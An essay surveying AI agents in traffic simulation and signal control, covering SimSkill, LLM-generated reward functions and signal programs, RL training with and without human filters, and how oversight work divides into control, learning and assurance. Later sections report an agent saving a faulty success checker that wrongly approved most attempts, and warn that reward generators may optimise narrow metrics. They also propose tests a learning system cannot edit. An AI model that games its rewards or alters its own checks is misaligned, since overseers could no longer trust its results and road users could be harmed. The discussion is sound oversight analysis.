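The researchers tested four of the methods without expert help, comparing them with a simulator's default settings. On a small artificial freeway with 400 vehicles, the best method reduced the average speed error from about 40 percent to 5 percent. But on a real section of Interstate 24, none of the four could adequately reproduce stop-and-go waves. A 10 percent change in settings that most methods ignore could more than double the speed error.

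These results show that supposedly automatic calibration has depended on experts. But performance improved when the researchers let the programs also adjust the neglected settings, so better software can take over some of this hidden work. All the methods were conventional search programs, which could not read a manual, or investigate a failed run and try a different approach, as an AI agent can.

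*SimSkill* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built for the traffic simulator SUMO. One part looks for gaps in the agent's abilities and sets a task, another attempts the task, and a third, the critic, examines the evidence. The agent saves what it learns as written instructions and code, which people can read and correct.

SimSkill went from 5 saved skills to 150 in about 80 hours on a laptop, mostly using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Thirty of the skills cover signals and junctions, and 21 cover calibration, estimation and the design of experiments. On two sets of 40 new tasks, the saved material raised the success rate by up to 25 percentage points, although it did not help every language model.

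The critic caught mistakes that an experienced engineer would look for. In one task, SimSkill tested a controller that predicts arriving traffic, with the minimum green time set arbitrarily to 8 seconds. In most decisions, the controller changed the lights as soon as this minimum allowed, so the result depended largely on the setting. The critic rejected the study, and the agent redesigned it. The second version did not show an advantage from prediction, and the critic accepted this negative result.

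*Decoupled Intelligence* (2026) divides simulation work among agents that create the traffic, run the simulator and calculate the results. The agent that creates the traffic may use only a road map that has passed validation, so it cannot send cars down roads that are not on the map.

Such agents can already do much of a modeller's technical work. However, they cannot learn from the simulator how the real street behaves. SimSkill's critic can detect an unfair comparison, but it needs outside measurements to determine how quickly cars leave the queue on Cross Street. If cameras count correctly, they could supply these measurements without an engineer at the kerb.

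### AI agents that write rewards and signal programs

Software can also write the reward function that a policy learns from. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) presents LEARN-Opt, which generates reward functions from only a text description of the system and its goal. The typical function it generated failed, so users have to generate many and keep the best.

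Failures matter less when the software can easily try again. If one reward in ten works, 20 independent attempts have an 88 percent chance of producing at least one that does. To identify a reward that works, LEARN-Opt devises its own performance measures. In traffic control, that would let the software make a policy choice. If told to "reduce congestion", it might measure only vehicle delay and select a reward that makes pedestrians wait. The experiments covered general control tasks, so they do not show how often this would happen at a junction.

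*EvolveSignal* (2025) and *EvoSignal* (2026) use language models to write the control program itself. The model repeatedly edits the code, and a simulator scores each version to guide the next edits. *EvolveSignal* looks for formulas that turn traffic data into fixed timings. Its formulas outperformed a classical method in artificial scenarios with heavy traffic. *EvoSignal* also gives the model a diagnosis of how traffic behaved under each version.

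In *EvoSignal*, the selected program no longer uses the language model when it controls the signals, and its code does not change. An engineer or another program can therefore inspect it before use, which is easier than supervising a model that produces a new answer every few seconds. But the search selects the program that performs best in one simulated scenario, so an agency would still have to test it on different traffic and then on the street.

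### Training without a human filter

Experts can also stop a policy from trying dangerous actions while it trains. *Unified Optimization of Traffic Signal and Lane Channelization for an Isolated Intersection* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared training with and without such restrictions at a simulated junction based on one in Seoul. Every 20 seconds, the controller chose a signal phase and set electronic lane markings, which could turn a straight-on lane into a left-turn lane. It had 36 combinations to choose from, so there were 1,296 (36 × 36) possible transitions from one choice to the next. Some of these would leave drivers in a lane that no longer allowed their turn.

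In one version, the researchers watched an animation of the training and banned transitions that looked harmful. In the other, the policy learned only from the reward, which was meant to be +1 when more vehicles got through than before and −1 when fewer did.

The versions with and without the human filter performed almost identically. Throughput differed only near full capacity with changing turning traffic, where 1.41 vehicles a second got through with the filter and 1.40 without it, a difference of about 36 vehicles an hour. Filtering also made training slightly faster.

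Human effort added very little to throughput, but the experiment did not measure safety. A simulated driver in the wrong lane blocks the cars behind. This lowers the reward, so the policy learns to avoid that transition. A real driver might swerve instead, and if nobody had to slow down, the near miss would not affect the reward. Kang and colleagues want a stricter safeguard for when the system is in use.

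The paper also contains a mistake that shows why rewards need checking. Its written algorithm gives +1 when throughput falls, the opposite of what the text describes. This is probably an error in the write-up, since the trained controller performed well, but anyone who copied the algorithm exactly would train a controller to hold traffic back. A careful engineer or a short automatic test could catch the error.

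### Control, learning and assurance

Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, explain why fewer interventions do not necessarily mean less oversight. Their paper, from October 2026, is about robots that improve themselves, and it separates three kinds of human work. Control effort means taking over from the machine. Learning effort includes demonstrations, corrections and labels that show whether an attempt succeeded. Assurance effort includes audits, calibration, approvals and keeping the checks up to date. The total is

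$$H=H_{\text{control}}+H_{\text{learning}}+H_{\text{assurance}}$$

As a robot improves, people need to take over less often, but they may have made many corrections to get it there. An update can make an old safety check unsuitable because the robot moves faster or reaches situations the check did not cover. The remaining failures may be subtler, so people must also improve the program that judges success.

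An operator might take control of a junction to clear a queue that the learned controller caused. If the log does not record who was in control, the next round of training could credit the controller with the recovery. Someone has to design that log and check that it works, even if operators rarely step in.

A rough calculation shows when total work might rise. Suppose Traffic-R1 saves 1.5 hours each weekday at ten junctions, as the working hours in its trial suggest. Suppose also that retraining and testing a new version takes 40 hours a month, or about 9.2 hours a week, however many junctions use it.

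| Hours a week | Manual, 10 junctions | Traffic-R1, 10 junctions | Manual, 100 junctions | Traffic-R1, 100 junctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 10 | 2.5 | 100 | 25 |
| Learning and assurance | 0 | 9.2 | 0 | 9.2 |
| Total | 10 | 11.7 | 100 | 34.2 |

With ten junctions, the operators' work falls by three-quarters but total work rises, whereas with 100 junctions total work falls by about two-thirds. The 40-hour figure is invented, and larger networks would probably need some extra testing, but the change in total work clearly depends on the size of the network.

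The initial work also has to pay for itself. Luo and colleagues express this as

$$\sum_i(s_i-m_i)>C_0$$

where $C_0$ is the work needed to set up the system, $s_i$ is the work saved each time the agency uses it, and $m_i$ is the maintenance. For Traffic-R1, two experts reviewed each of 3,000 scenarios. At two minutes per review, that comes to 200 hours. A saving of 1.5 hours a day would repay it in about 133 working days if there were no maintenance. In the ten-junction example, maintenance exceeds the savings, so the system would never repay the time, although the shorter queues might still justify it.

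Luo and colleagues argue that total oversight could increase, but they do not measure it. They describe robot-training methods in which people intervened less as performance improved, but they give no totals covering control, learning and assurance. Traffic agencies' experience provides some indirect support. In the 2010 survey of adaptive control, more than half of the agencies found operation more demanding than with conventional signals. The team on Interstate 24 went through 16 software releases while operators left most decisions to the system. Neither case separates hours of control from hours of learning and assurance.

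### Can software do the checking?

The main objection to this argument is that software can also take over learning and assurance. SimSkill did both in its simulator. During its 80 hours, it checked its saved material 54 times and made 261 revisions. The yearly updates to Bay Area traffic forecasts also ran without an engineer's adjustments.

The robot studies that Luo and colleagues review show that automatically checking updates before adopting them can improve performance. When one AI agent repeatedly revised the software around another, accepting every revision made performance worse within a few rounds. Accepting only revisions that beat the current version raised success on simulated tasks from 51 to 67 percent. With a different system, Robo-COP, the success rate was 73.8 percent when only verified improvements were adopted and 65.8 percent when updates followed a fixed schedule.

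Automatic checks can also fail badly. In the simulated robot system SEAR, an agent saved a faulty program for recognizing success. The program approved 699 later attempts, 91 percent of them wrongly. That run ended with a success rate of 4.6 percent, compared with 15.5 and 23.6 percent in two similar runs without the program. Retraining a traffic model on a stuck detector's readings can cause the same kind of mistake.

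An engineer, or a second program with separate evidence, might have noticed that something was wrong with SEAR's results. Luo and colleagues recommend tests that the learning system cannot change. In the robot project ENPIRE, people helped build the safety and verification tools at the beginning, and the AI agents that later improved the robots could use these tools but not edit them. A city could similarly prevent the software that updates its signal controllers from changing the controllers' tests or the pass mark.

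Such an arrangement could greatly reduce assurance work, but the protected test goes out of date. For example, it might measure drivers' delay well but miss a new problem with electric scooters. Software could search complaints and crash reports for signs of such problems and suggest a new measurement. If the same software could also make the change, the test would no longer be protected, so a person or a separately controlled system would have to approve it.

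The evidence for automating these checks comes mostly from simulations, and the evidence that total human work will grow is mostly indirect. A traffic agency could get better evidence by recording the hours people spend on control, learning and assurance. It would need to start before installation, log the three separately, and include work by the vendor and outside experts. Otherwise, work that moved from the control room to the vendor's office would look as if software had taken it over.
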